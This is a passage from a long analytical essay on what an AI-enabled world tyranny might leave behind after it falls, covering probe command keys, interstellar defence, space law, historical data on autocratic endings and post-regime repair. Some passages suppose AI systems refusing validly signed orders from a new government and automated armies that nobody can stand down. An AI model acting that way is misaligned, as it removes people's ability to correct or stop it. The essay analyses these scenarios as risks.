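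After the fall, control of the settlements would depend on what had happened to that key. If the successors captured it, they could redirect or shut down any machine that still obeyed signed orders. If the ruler had destroyed it, nobody could give such an order again, and the machines would follow their last instructions indefinitely. If a loyal officer had escaped with a copy, he could give orders too. Suppose he transmitted on the day of the fall, and the successors found the key and transmitted a month later. Both messages would travel at the speed of light, so his would reach every settlement a month before theirs. If it told the machines to accept only a new key, they would reject the successors' orders.

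The successors could also try to break the key. A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge many of the signatures in common use today, although cryptographers have designed others that they expect to resist one. A probe launched in the regime's tenth year might rely on signatures that people could forge by its hundredth. But anyone else with the same computer could forge them too, and settlements that receive contradictory orders with valid signatures may do something that nobody intended.

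The regime could also have prepared its machines for a change of government. British prime ministers write sealed letters to the commanders of nuclear-armed submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. A probe could carry similar instructions. For example, it might expect a signed message every year and permanently stop listening to Earth if two years passed without one. An AI system that carried the regime's values might refuse even a correctly signed order if it concluded that someone had forced a captured official to sign it, so a new government that obtained the signing key might still not be able to control the probe.

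### Taking a settled system by force

If the machines ignored their orders, the successors could try to conquer the settlements. That would be difficult if defence dominance held between star systems, meaning that defending a system takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Forethought argues that the first distribution of star systems might then last indefinitely, except for any systems the owners chose to trade or give away.

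An attacker has to cross a huge distance and slow down before it can occupy another star system. Slowing down takes fuel and produces a bright exhaust pointing towards the defenders, who can draw on the industry of their whole system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a defender could surround its star with a cloud of dust, which would almost certainly destroy anything that arrived close to the speed of light. Distance also makes trade and communication slow, so neighbours have less to fight about. Some writers have suggested that difficult terrain similarly helps explain why South America has had relatively few wars between states.

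In a more detailed argument about war between galaxies, 80,000 Hours argues that an attacker would aim a laser at where its target had been millions of years earlier. Widening the beam would soon make it too weak to do much damage, and since space is almost empty, a defender who keeps moving is very hard to hit. Missiles can correct their course as they get closer, but they travel more slowly than the light from their own launch, so the defender may see them coming.

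These arguments are weaker between neighbouring stars, where the worked case's first settlements would be. A missile travelling at 0.9 of light speed would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch if it came from the Andromeda galaxy, but less than six months after if it came from the nearest star. A laser is also much easier to focus over the shorter distance. An attacker at the nearest star would need a mirror, or an array of mirrors, about 500 kilometres across to concentrate near-infrared light on a spot 200 kilometres wide. An attacker in Andromeda would need an array nearly twice as wide as the distance from Earth to the sun.

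Moving targets would still have a good chance of surviving. A laser fired from the nearest star relies on information that is more than eight years old when the beam arrives. If a space station had since changed its speed by just one metre per second, it could be about 265,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it. Earth can't dodge, however, and *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017) argues that "anything stationary and visible is dead" in a space war, and that planets are therefore deathtraps. Anyone who could capture an asteroid could send it at a planet. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* cites Ian Crawford and Stephen Baxter's related point that Earth's strong gravity would speed up any rock thrown at it. The article concludes that war in space would leave everyone worse off. Mutual fear might therefore keep the peace, rather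 than anyone's ability to defend their home.

Another doubt is whether both sides would be equally strong, as the argument assumes. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of one version of the argument, accepts that the conclusion is probably right but objects that assuming equal sides makes the reasoning circular. This objection is fair, since a 30-gram payload that landed last year could not match the strength of a solar system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says its authors know of no canonical discussion of the question, and that popular portrayals of interstellar war favour the attacker. The case for defence dominance is plausible, but it rests on a few pages of reasoning about weapons that nobody has built.

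If young settlements are weak, the successors might be able to take some of them. Suppose again that each settlement takes 31 years to build its industry, and that the successors send a force at 0.9 of light speed on the day of the fall. The force reaches a system 20 light years away in year 82, about 16 years after the settlement there has finished building. In systems more than about 135 light years away, it arrives while the settlement is still building, and beyond 360 light years it arrives before the settlers do. The nearest settlements are therefore the hardest to take by force because they have had the most time to prepare, even though they are the easiest to reach from Earth.

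If attack were easier than defence everywhere, the regime's claims would be less permanent, but that isn't clearly better for the successors. The settlements could attack too, and they would know exactly where Earth would be. Each side might decide to strike first. Over the long run, star systems would tend to go to whoever had the most industry, and a regime whose machines had already settled hundreds of systems might well be stronger than a government that held only one.

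### Drift and alien competitors

Even a permanent settlement might not keep the regime's values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book on the long-term future, the economist Robin Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can last almost indefinitely while their values change a great deal. He adds that software doesn't age but still decays. If he is right, the settlements' inhabitants might become better than the tyrant, or simply different, but the regime's successors on Earth would still have lost those star systems.

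Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for settling space leaves less room for drift than most, because every probe goes straight to its final destination. At most about two steps separate the original society from its furthest colony. Writers have usually imagined short hops from star to star, with each colony founding the next. Over hundreds of hops, small changes add up, and competition rewards the colonies that expand fastest. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore expect direct expansion to be easier to control centrally. They also suggest that a single decision-maker could set the probes' programming permanently, though it is unsettled whether engineers can make an AI system's values that stable.

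Hanson also objects to talk of "forever" because he thinks no monopoly would be permanent, even if the values never changed. He expects that in roughly a billion years, any power that came to dominate Earth's civilisation would meet "grabby" aliens, which expand and take what they can.

This is a good reason not to call the regime's legacy eternal, but it would be little comfort to the successors. A billion years is a thousand times as long as the million-year future in the earlier examples. Aliens could also end the monopoly without taking anything back. If defence dominance held, they would stop the regime's settlements from expanding but leave them what they already had. If it didn't, the aliens might take the settlements and Earth as well, and there is no reason to expect them to return any of it to the people the regime had wronged.

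His date is also very uncertain, because nobody has detected an alien civilisation. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99% of light speed could have reached us by now from about 388 million galaxies if they had set out five billion years ago. None seem to have come. Competitors may be rare and far away, or interstellar settlement may be harder than the calculations suggest, in which case the regime's probes would also be less of a worry.

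### Claims inside the solar system

Space law matters most near Earth, where a successor could enforce it. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids national appropriation of outer space and celestial bodies by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, "or by any other means". A regime that claimed the Moon would gain no title to it, and neither would its successor.

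A ruler might try to avoid the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national claims by claiming the Moon as a private person. Most lawyers think that wouldn't work, because the treaty makes states responsible for what their citizens do in space. A US federal court also dismissed the case of Gregory Nemitz, an American who claimed the asteroid Eros and billed NASA $20 in parking fees after it landed a spacecraft there in 2001.

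Ownership of material taken from the ground is more contentious. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell resources they extract in space, but states that this is not a claim of sovereignty. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords in 2020. These non-binding principles likewise state that extracting resources isn't inherently appropriation. About 60 countries had signed by early 2026, but China and Russia had not. The Accords also provide for "safety zones", in which countries would warn and consult each other to avoid interfering with each other's work. Critics worry that a zone around the Moon's best ice deposit would amount to owning it.

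A working group of the United Nations space committee has been drafting principles on space resources and is due to finish in 2027, but they would be recommendations rather than law. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went much further and declared the resources of the solar system the common heritage of mankind. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China do not.

The distinction between owning a place and owning what is extracted from it works for a small mine but not for a project like Armstrong and Sandberg's. A regime that took Mercury apart to build solar collectors could say that it had only extracted the planet, never claimed it, and would then own the collectors. These could capture a large share of the sun's output, while Earth receives about one part in two billion. Some of the regime's supporters might be running the collectors when it fell. *Preparing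 for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that established industry in space has a physical advantage over latecomers, who must first climb out of Earth's gravity. The regime's successors might therefore have a good legal case but no way to reach the collectors.

The same paper suggests that clear rules could help earlier, because other countries would be more likely to stop a grab in time if it plainly broke international law. That applies only to a regime still on its way to world power, since no other country would be left to object once it ruled the whole world. The regime could also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice.

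### What a successor inherits

A change of government doesn't normally end a state's rights or debts. The leading case concerns Federico Tinoco, who seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fell two years later. His successors cancelled his contracts, and Britain objected on behalf of two companies. In 1923 the arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, ruled that a government in effective control can bind its country even if it took power illegally. But he rejected both British claims, one because the contract had violated Costa Rica's constitution, and the other because a bank had paid out money it knew was for Tinoco's personal use as he prepared to flee. A successor can therefore escape some of a tyrant's commitments, but not solely because he was a tyrant.

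The regime's successors would probably inherit its machines in space but not the territory it claimed there. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registered an object keeps jurisdiction over it wherever it goes, while a territorial claim that was void when the regime made it remains void after the regime falls. The successors might also inherit liability, since a state that launches an object can be liable for the damage it does, and renouncing the regime's probes wouldn't obviously end that liability.

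Settling who owns the regime's property in space gets harder if the world breaks up into several countries. The 1983 convention on how new states divide property and debts has never come into force. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia took over its place in most treaties, but the main Soviet launch site was in Kazakhstan, and Russia has paid rent for it since 1994. After a world regime falls, one successor might have the launcher, another the radio dishes and a third part of the secret key.

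Any of the successor states could renounce the regime's claims, but giving up a claim doesn't decide who gets the territory. Japan renounced the Kuril Islands in the peace treaty of 1951, which didn't assign them to another country. Japan and Russia still disagree about which islands Japan gave up, and they have never signed a peace treaty with each other. If one successor state renounced a mine on the Moon, another might take it over.

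The regime might also have sold or given star systems to its supporters. Forethought notes that an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and under a tyranny those people would mostly be the regime's supporters. Successors often let the owners keep such property. French revolutionaries confiscated land from the Church and from nobles who had fled, and sold much of it. When the monarchy returned in 1814, the king's new constitution confirmed the buyers' titles, because taking the land back would have made enemies of a large part of the country. Eleven years later, the state voted to compensate the nobles.

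The law could guide how the successors handle claims around other stars, but it could do little to control the settlers. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty sets no outer limit, so it appears to cover other star systems, whereas the Moon Agreement applies only to ours. Neither treaty provides a court that could order a settlement 40 light years away to leave, or anyone to carry out the order. In practice, whoever took possession first might end up with title because nobody could remove them.

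Under older law, arriving first was not enough to establish a claim to territory. In the 1928 Island of Palmas case, the arbitrator held that Spain's discovery of the island couldn't prevail over the Netherlands' long and peaceful exercise of authority there. By that standard, a probe's claim would be weak if it had only landed but strong if it had run a whole star system for a thousand years. If the settlements had inhabitants with interests of their own, whether people or digital minds, they might have the best claim of all, because they would have been born there and would have taken nothing from anyone.

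## When the fall itself is a war or a collapse

The legacies described so far, from taught values to distant probes, are already in place when the regime falls. The fall itself can also do lasting damage. A ruler might use his worst weapons before he loses them, or the machines that feed everyone might stop. In the worked case, 7.2 billion people survive the invented regime, but only if its fall doesn't kill many of them.

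### How autocracies have ended

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, catalogues 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the basic rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime can therefore outlive its ruler, as Egypt's did when Anwar Sadat was assassinated and Hosni Mubarak succeeded him. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

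How a regime ended made a large difference to whether democracy followed. Geddes and colleagues call an ending coerced if it came through a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion, and uncoerced if it came through an election or a rule change by insiders. Fewer than one in five coerced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of uncoerced ones.

| Type of regime | Who holds power | Share of endings that were coerced | Rulers exiled, jailed or killed after losing office |
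|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist | One person, whom neither a party nor the army can restrain | Over 80% | 69% |
| Dominant-party | A ruling party | Over 60% | 37% |
| Military | Officers who can restrain their leader | Under half | Between the other two |

An AI-enabled tyranny would most resemble a personalist regime, the type most likely to end violently and least likely to become a democracy. According to data from the political scientist Hein Goemans for 1946 to 2008, reported by Good Authority, 70% of personalist rulers lost office through coups, revolts or other irregular means, compared with 19% of rulers in one-party states. 80% of personalist rulers ended up in jail, in exile or dead.

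These figures don't prove that violence prevents democracy. Weak institutions may make both a violent transition and another dictatorship more likely, and Geddes and colleagues did not adjust for such differences between countries. Prospects for democracy have also improved since the Cold War. From 1990 to 2010, about half of the personalist regimes that ended were replaced by democracies.

A later update, *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022), covers 123 regimes and 181 leaders between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Among leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years, 31% died in office, revolts removed 24%, and coups removed 10%. A year after such a leader left, the same regime was still in power in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and the country had become a democracy in 24%. The share that became democracies was 48% after leaders who had ruled for less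 than 20 years.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that long-serving rulers hollow out the institutions a democracy would need. But they also found that repression usually eases within five years of a ruler's departure, and eases most after long personal rule. This easing may only be a return to normal, because repression tends to rise towards the end of a long reign.

Coups are rare among those long-serving rulers, but they are the most common ending in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018), which covers more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds from 1789 to 2016. Changes guided by the rulers themselves were also very common. Wars between states ended many regimes around the time of Napoleon and again at the end of the Second World War, but a world government could not end that way.

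### Defeat, negotiation and sudden collapse

Nazi Germany kept fighting until Allied armies had occupied most of the country. The historian Rüdiger Overmans estimated that about 1.2 million German soldiers died between January and May 1945, when the war was already lost. Hitler had no refuge and could expect no mercy. On 19 March he ordered his own forces to destroy Germany's bridges, factories and power plants so that the enemy couldn't use them. The armaments minister Albert Speer and many officers and local officials avoided carrying out most of the order. After the war, West Germany became a democracy and East Germany another dictatorship, largely because of which army had occupied each.

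Poland's communists instead negotiated with the outlawed trade union Solidarity in early 1989, allowed a partly free election that June, and lost nearly every seat they had opened to competition. By the end of the summer they had accepted a prime minister from Solidarity's side. Under the same settlement, General Jaruzelski, who had imposed martial law in 1981, became president. According to Geddes and colleagues, 80% of party rulers whose regimes gave way to democracy escaped exile, prison and violent death, compared with 36% of those whose regimes gave way to another autocracy.

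The Polish communists also knew that Mikhail Gorbachev would not send Soviet troops to save them. In Romania, where Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled personally and refused to negotiate, about a thousand people died before soldiers shot him on 25 December. Violence followed even some of the peaceful exits of 1989. Geddes and colleagues calculate that about 61% of formerly communist countries, counting the new states that emerged, democratised after the old regime collapsed, but many of these countries had civil wars.

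Syria's regime looked secure until less than two weeks before it fell. The Assad family had held power for 54 years and survived more than 13 years of civil war. Rebels attacked on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo within days and entered Damascus on 8 December. Many soldiers took off their uniforms and went home. Bashar al-Assad's allies were weakened or busy with other wars, but Russia gave him refuge. The rebels told civil servants to keep working, and Assad's prime minister stayed to hand over power. Three months later, violence on the coast killed about 1,400 people, most of them Alawite civilians, according to United Nations investigators.

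Several more leaders lost power in 2025 and 2026, though none of these cases resembled the end of an entrenched tyranny. In October 2025, an army unit in Madagascar joined anti-government protesters, and its colonel became president. According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and took him to the United States to face trial for drug trafficking. His vice-president took over, so his removal alone didn't end the regime.

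Voters removed other leaders. Swissinfo's *How do autocracies and dictatorships come to an end?* reports that in March 2026 Nepalis voted out politicians who had proposed Chinese-style internet shutdowns, and that Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election a month later. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (2026), in the Journal of Democracy, notes that such defeats are not uncommon. But these leaders still had to face elections they could lose, and a ruler without effective checks would not.

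In Poland, Syria and Madagascar, rulers fell partly because people they depended on would no longer fight for them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that long-serving rulers who died in office usually had an elite that agreed on using repression, while those who lost power early had usually suffered high-level defections. A ruler with automated forces would be much less exposed to defections, so people might have to remove him by more destructive means.

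### What could make the end worse

A personalist ruler has good reason to fear losing power. According to Geddes and colleagues, when another autocracy replaced a personalist regime, only 16% of the fallen rulers avoided exile, prison and violent death. Even when democracy followed, only 36% did. Other research has found that rulers who fear punishment are more likely to start wars, so Geddes and colleagues suggest that outsiders may have to offer a personalist dictator safe exile. A world ruler would have no other country to flee to, so he would have to trust a promise of safety from the people he had oppressed.

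He might also have weapons that could kill a large part of humanity. The evidence on whether a cornered ruler would use them is mixed. Germany had made about 12,000 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun, but Hitler never ordered its use on the battlefield, even in his last weeks. For most of the war he probably feared that the Allies would retaliate with poison gas. A world ruler facing rebels with no such weapons would have less to fear. His subordinates might also be less of an obstacle, because obedient machines would have carried out the demolition order that Speer and the local officials ignored.

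A ruler might even arrange for the weapons to fire after his death. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its nuclear missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. Perimeter reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker. A tyrant could leave it to a machine set to launch if he died, so that nobody would dare to kill him. But this deters only people who know about it, and plotters who don't could trigger the launch by killing him.

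#### Forces that fight on

The German army stopped fighting in May 1945 because Hitler's successor, Admiral Dönitz, authorised the surrender and the soldiers obeyed. If an automated army accepted orders only from a ruler who had died without passing on his codes, nobody could order it to stop fighting. Landmines are a very crude version of this problem because they stay armed after a war ends. In Cambodia, mines and other leftover explosives have killed nearly 20,000 people since the Khmer Rouge fell in 1979.

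More complicated machines wear out sooner. If 5% of the remaining robots broke down each month and nobody repaired them, about half would be broken within 14 months. But if automated factories kept repairing and replacing them, the fighting could continue until someone destroyed the factories, which might also supply everyone else.

#### Rival factions with separate systems

The regime could also split. Sudan's army and a paramilitary force called the Rapid Support Forces seized power together in 2021. Their leaders then quarrelled over how to merge the two forces, which went to war with each other in April 2023. The fighting has driven more than 12 million people from their homes. A regime whose police, army and space programme each had its own AI system could break up in the same way.

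Such a war might be more likely if each faction had its own AI system. Each would find it hard to judge how capable the other's system was, and might expect whoever first disabled the other side's computers to win, in which case waiting would be dangerous. Automated forces would also remove one of the usual limits on a civil war, the supply of willing recruits.

#### Supplies that nobody knows how to run

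About a quarter of the world's workers are in farming. After decades of automation, that share might fall to almost zero, and few people would know how to run a water system or a power grid without the machines. In February 2021, the Texas grid came within about five minutes of a complete shutdown that could have lasted for weeks or months. Operators prevented it by cutting off power to millions of homes, which no one could do if people had forgotten how the grid worked.

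People would have little time to learn, because the world's grain stocks would last less than four months if nothing replaced them, and roughly half of humanity depends on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which comes from large factories. Sienicki and Sienicki note that essential institutions can fail together if they share models or infrastructure. In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at once and stopped flights and hospital appointments around the world. A world regime would probably have standardised far more than that, and might have made its food and power systems depend on commands from the same centre as its weapons.

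People might recover even from a disaster on this scale. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that because people live in many places and under different conditions, anyone predicting extinction has to explain why every safeguard and every population would fail. If half of the 7.2 billion survivors in the worked case died, about as many people would be left as were alive in 1970. But there would be far fewer farmers and mechanics among them than there were in 1970, and they might still be fighting the regime's machines.

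### What could make it milder

The same obedience could also end the fighting within minutes. If the successors gained control of the command system with its codes intact, they could order every weapon to stand down and every farm and power station to carry on as before. A human army is much harder to dissolve than a robot one, because dismissed soldiers need jobs and may hold grudges. When the American authorities in Iraq disbanded its army in May 2003, several hundred thousand trained men lost their jobs, and some of them joined the insurgency.

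A ruler who relied on machines would also have fewer human accomplices. His successors would have fewer people to fear or pardon, and could more easily offer him a deal that covered everyone who might otherwise fight for him.

AI might help rival factions reach an agreement too. Forethought suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI systems to obey it, provided each side could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm this. Factions within a regime could do the same, but they would need to trust their inspection tools during a crisis, and nobody yet has tools that reliable.

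The main danger of a quick change of command is that it might only replace one tyrant with another. Someone who captured an obedient army would need almost no one's support to keep it, and would probably inherit the regime's surveillance as well. Even a bloodless coup could therefore leave the world's political prospects no better than before. The successors could reduce this risk by dividing the codes among several people before giving any orders, but whoever captured them would have to agree.

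### Luke Kemp on collapse

Some historians think collapse has a worse reputation than it deserves. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that what we call civilisation has mostly been hierarchies in which some people dominate others, a kind of society he calls Goliath. As El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now* summarises the argument, wealth concentrates over time and brings control over politics, information and force, which makes the society brittle and less able to correct its mistakes. When it collapses, power fragments, and life often improves for people outside the elite.

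Skeletons provide some of the best evidence. In a 2005 study of European heights over two thousand years, the economists Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten found that people grew taller in the fifth and sixth centuries, as the western Roman empire broke up. Taller people have usually eaten better or been ill less often as children. Many Romans had paid heavy taxes or lived as slaves, so some of their descendants were plausibly better off without the empire.

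Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse than past ones. Roman peasants could go on farming when the state disappeared, but most people today depend on supplies they couldn't produce themselves. Past rulers fought over their collapsing states with swords, while today's could use nuclear weapons. Modern societies are so closely connected that a collapse might leave no unaffected region to help the others. He adds that the threats from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change have common causes and can make each other worse.

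Other scholars give a much darker account of what followed Rome. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins showed that good pottery and tiled roofs disappeared from ordinary homes across much of the west, and that cattle became smaller. People may have grown taller because so many others had died, leaving more land for each survivor. Steven Pinker and Ian Morris have separately argued that strong states greatly reduced violent death, so people who no longer had to pay a state's taxes might have been in more danger from their neighbours.

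The pessimistic half of Kemp's argument is also open to doubt. Close connections spread shocks, but they let people send help too. A country whose harvest fails can now import grain, which a Roman province cut off from the sea mostly could not. This objection works for a disaster that leaves much of the world intact, but it is much weaker if the collapse begins in a single system that everyone depends on.

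An AI-enabled world tyranny would probably strengthen both halves of Kemp's argument. Its subjects would be more completely dominated than any Roman peasant was, so they would have more to gain from its end, but they would also be less able to feed themselves. On this view, it is best for a tyranny to collapse while many people still know how to live without it.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Delay has another danger, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". In his example for Forethought, the leaders of a world government can secure their power for only 10 years at first. They use those years to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. Their rule could last indefinitely even though no single step makes it permanent.

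Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of falling declines. Suppose the first stage lasts 10 years and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before. If the regime had a 10% chance of falling in every stage, it would almost certainly fall eventually, but would have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten stages, which total 10,230 years. If the chance of falling instead started at 10% and halved with each stage, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

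MacAskill thinks rulers would have a strong motive to stay in power. Power helps a ruler protect whatever he values, and giving it up may look reckless if he expects his enemies to take it. AI advisers could tell him how to keep it, and a longer life would give him more to gain from doing so. The point of no return might therefore come well before anyone has invented the technology that makes his rule permanent.

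Rulers have long wanted to make their power last, but they have rarely managed it. The median autocratic regime in Geddes and colleagues' data lasted 14 years, and the median personalist regime lasted eight. Each step rulers took to extend their hold on power protected them against the dangers they could foresee, but something else often removed them. MacAskill's argument depends on AI changing this by predicting threats much better and replacing the people who used to defect.

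MacAskill adds that a group might first secure its own power and only later begin to make particular laws permanent. A regime that fell in its sixtieth year might therefore have made some of its policies permanent without having secured its hold on power.

### Remove the regime or wait?

In the fortieth year of the worked case, people could try to overthrow the regime by force or wait 20 years for an exit they expect to be fairly safe. In this example, each year of waiting carries a 1% chance that the regime's rule becomes permanent, and the exit, if it comes, carries a 2% risk of unrecoverable collapse. All these numbers are invented.

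If the regime has a 1% chance of becoming permanent each year, the chance that it does not become permanent in 20 years is 0.99 to the power 20, or 81.8%. If its end then carries a 2% risk of unrecoverable collapse, the chance of avoiding both outcomes is 0.98 times that, or 80.2%. Waiting therefore carries a 19.8% risk of permanent loss. If the two outcomes are equally bad and an uprising would certainly succeed, an uprising is better than waiting whenever its risk of causing unrecoverable collapse is below 19.8%.

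This limit is surprisingly high, and almost all of it comes from the assumed 1%. The table shows the total risk of permanent loss from waiting, including the 2% exit risk.

| Yearly chance that rule becomes permanent | Wait 5 years | Wait 10 years | Wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 6.8% | 11.4% | 19.8% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 19.9% | 34.6% |

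Nobody in year 40 could confidently tell a yearly chance of 0.1% from one of 1%, so a group that wanted to fight could justify almost any war by choosing the higher number. The chance might also rise each year if the regime were approaching escape velocity, which would make waiting worse than the table shows.

#### Risings that fail

The calculation so far assumes that the uprising succeeds. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a count of 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024, and roughly as many attempts failed. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in 2008 that only 26% of major violent resistance campaigns since 1900 had succeeded, compared with 53% of nonviolent ones. In a broader set of 680 episodes in which a political system was changing, in either direction, only about 32% produced a new type of regime, according to Our World in Data's *Democratic change* (2026). An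 automated army would probably lower the odds of success further.

If an uprising fails, the world still has to wait for the regime to end, and the ruler may use the attempt as a reason to tighten his control. The next table shows the highest risk of unrecoverable collapse that an uprising could carry and still be better than waiting. It assumes that this risk is the same whether or not the uprising succeeds, and that a failed uprising leaves the same 20 years to wait.

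| Assumption about the rising | Highest acceptable risk of unrecoverable collapse |
|---|---|
| Certain to succeed | 19.8% |
| Succeeds half the time, and failure changes nothing | 11.0% |
| Succeeds 26% of the time, and failure changes nothing | 6.0% |
| Succeeds half the time, and failure doubles the yearly chance of permanent rule | 3.1% |
| Succeeds 26% of the time, and failure doubles the yearly chance of permanent rule | None |

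In the last row, the uprising would be worse than waiting even with no risk of collapse. If failure doubles the yearly chance of permanent rule, the uprising needs at least a 43% chance of success to be worth attempting on this measure.

A successful rising may also bring in a new tyrant, as most coerced endings have. Suppose four in five successful risings led to another tyranny with the same risks, while the exit after 20 years reliably led to freedom. Then even a rising that was certain to succeed would be better than waiting only if its risk of collapse were below 4.7%. This comparison probably favours waiting too much, since the later exit might also bring in a new tyrant.

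#### Deaths and 20 more years of rule

The invented regime kills 800 million people in 60 years. If it kills at a steady rate, another 20 years means about 267 million more deaths. A war to remove it that killed fewer people than that would save lives overall. But if the regime had done most of its killing early, the same war might kill many more people than it saved. The war would also kill different people from those the regime would have killed, and few of them would have agreed to the risk.

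Someone who cares only about expected value over a million-year future would give these deaths little weight, because a one-percentage-point change in the risk of permanent loss would be worth 10,000 years of normal value. Many people would reject that reasoning, perhaps because they think it wrong to start a war that kills 100 million people for a small change in a probability that nobody can measure.

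Waiting also means 20 more years under the tyranny for more than seven billion people, and a larger legacy. In year 40, everyone over 58 was an adult before the takeover, so there would still be experienced judges and teachers. By year 60, only people of 78 or older would remember adult life without the regime. Successors who launched probes at 0.9 of light speed in year 40 would overtake the regime's first probes 216 light years from Earth, compared with 360 if they launched in year 60. With the earlier launch, the regime's machines would be first to reach only about a fifth as many stars.

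The ruler might die sooner than expected. According to the political scientist Brian Taylor, quoted in Democracy Digest's *Russia's coming post-Putin power struggle*, 56% of personalist autocracies change regime within five years of a ruler's death. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, also conclude that the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power is especially likely to cause a crisis. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, however, expect the same regime to continue in most such cases. The rebels couldn't hope to gain from the ruler's death if he didn't age or had left a digital copy in charge.

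A third choice may be an agreed exit in year 45, if the ruler would accept one. With the same 2% risk of collapse, the total risk of permanent loss would be 6.8%, much lower than the risk of waiting until year 60. The ruler would have to believe that his successors would keep their promises, and what happened to Augusto Pinochet might make him wary. Chile's dictator gave up the presidency in 1990, stayed on as head of the army for eight more years and became a senator for life, but British police arrested him in London in October 1998.

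## What a successor can repair

Some of a regime's damage shrinks without anyone's help. The population may grow back, and each generation passes on only part of what the regime taught. Repair is the improvement a successor adds to this recovery. If a government reforms the schools and the old opinions then decline, it can take credit only for the part of the decline that the reforms caused.

The most valuable repairs may be less obvious ones that prevent small but permanent losses. In the earlier example of taught values, a school reform that lowered the transmission rate from 75% to 50% would be a remarkable achievement, but it would save only about 6 years of normal value. Preventing a permanent loss of 0.1% would save 1,000 years over a million-year future.

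### What to do first

This suggests that a successor should first stop any damage that is still becoming irreversible, then make it safe to disagree in public, and only then settle who was to blame and who owns what.

A successor's first job is to stop AI systems that control weapons or train their own replacements, probes that still accept orders, and anyone destroying records. East Germany's Stasi tried to destroy millions of documents during the revolution of 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi* (1991). According to visitBerlin, the destruction in Berlin ended only when protesters stormed the Stasi's headquarters on 15 January 1990, more than two months after the Wall had opened. A regime with digital records could destroy far more in that time.

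Delay matters even more with probes. In the worked case, a radio signal sent on the day the invented regime falls takes 200 years to reach the regime's first probes, if they are still flying. If the successors wait one year to send it, it arrives after 205 years, because the probes keep moving away.

The successors can stop a system without switching it off. The systems that run farms and power stations may have to keep working for years, so the successors would freeze them in their present form, cut their links to weapons, and forbid further training. Likewise, the first message to a probe should be an order to wait, since an order to destroy itself can't be withdrawn.

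A new government should allow open disagreement before it assigns blame, because it will make mistakes about who did what and people must be able to point them out. Open disagreement may also weaken what the regime taught. In their 2012 working paper, Voigtländer and Voth used a question from the 1996 German survey about whether people's families and friends agreed about foreigners. A town's voting before 1933 usually predicted a respondent's views of Jews where family and friends agreed, but the link was mostly weak or absent where they didn't. The results don't show whether agreement preserves prejudice or the reverse, and the groups who reported disagreement were small. Still, they are some reason to think that disagreement among family and friends makes old views harder to pass on.

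One objection to delay is that victims have already waited long enough, and there is evidence for acting early. *Trust in Government and Government Effectiveness* finds that among measures to remove tainted officials in post-communist states, only early ones were clearly associated with more trust in government. A successor therefore shouldn't wait decades to assign blame. It can also suspend senior officials at once, with pay and without a verdict, because leaving a secret police chief in office is dangerous as well as unjust. The officials' trials can wait until there is a court that might acquit them.

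### Denazification and re-education

After 1945, the Allies tried to change the values of the whole German population. They licensed the newspapers, rewrote school curricula and made millions of people fill in questionnaires about their past. About two million people received some punishment. The occupying powers ran separate programmes, which researchers can compare.

The American denazification programme was the most ambitious and affected about a quarter of the people in its zone. It dealt quickly with many minor offenders and left the most important cases until last, when the authorities had lost interest in being severe. Berlin's AlliiertenMuseum notes that the dismissals soon caused a shortage of administrators. By 1948, more than 80% of the dismissed civil servants were back at work. German support for the programme fell from 57% in 1946 to 17% in 1949. In the Bavarian district of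 Wolfratshausen, where a fifth of the inhabitants had been Nazi Party members, the district head and his associate stamped "nothing prejudicial known" on every questionnaire.

The British concentrated on powerful Nazis and tried to keep dismissals few. Germans in their zone mostly complained that the programme was too lenient. The Soviets removed senior officials, especially judges, but invited ordinary Nazi Party members to join the communists.

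Voigtländer and Voth compared these zones using the 1996 and 2006 surveys. They adjusted for how each town had voted between 1890 and 1933, since some places were more anti-Semitic to begin with.

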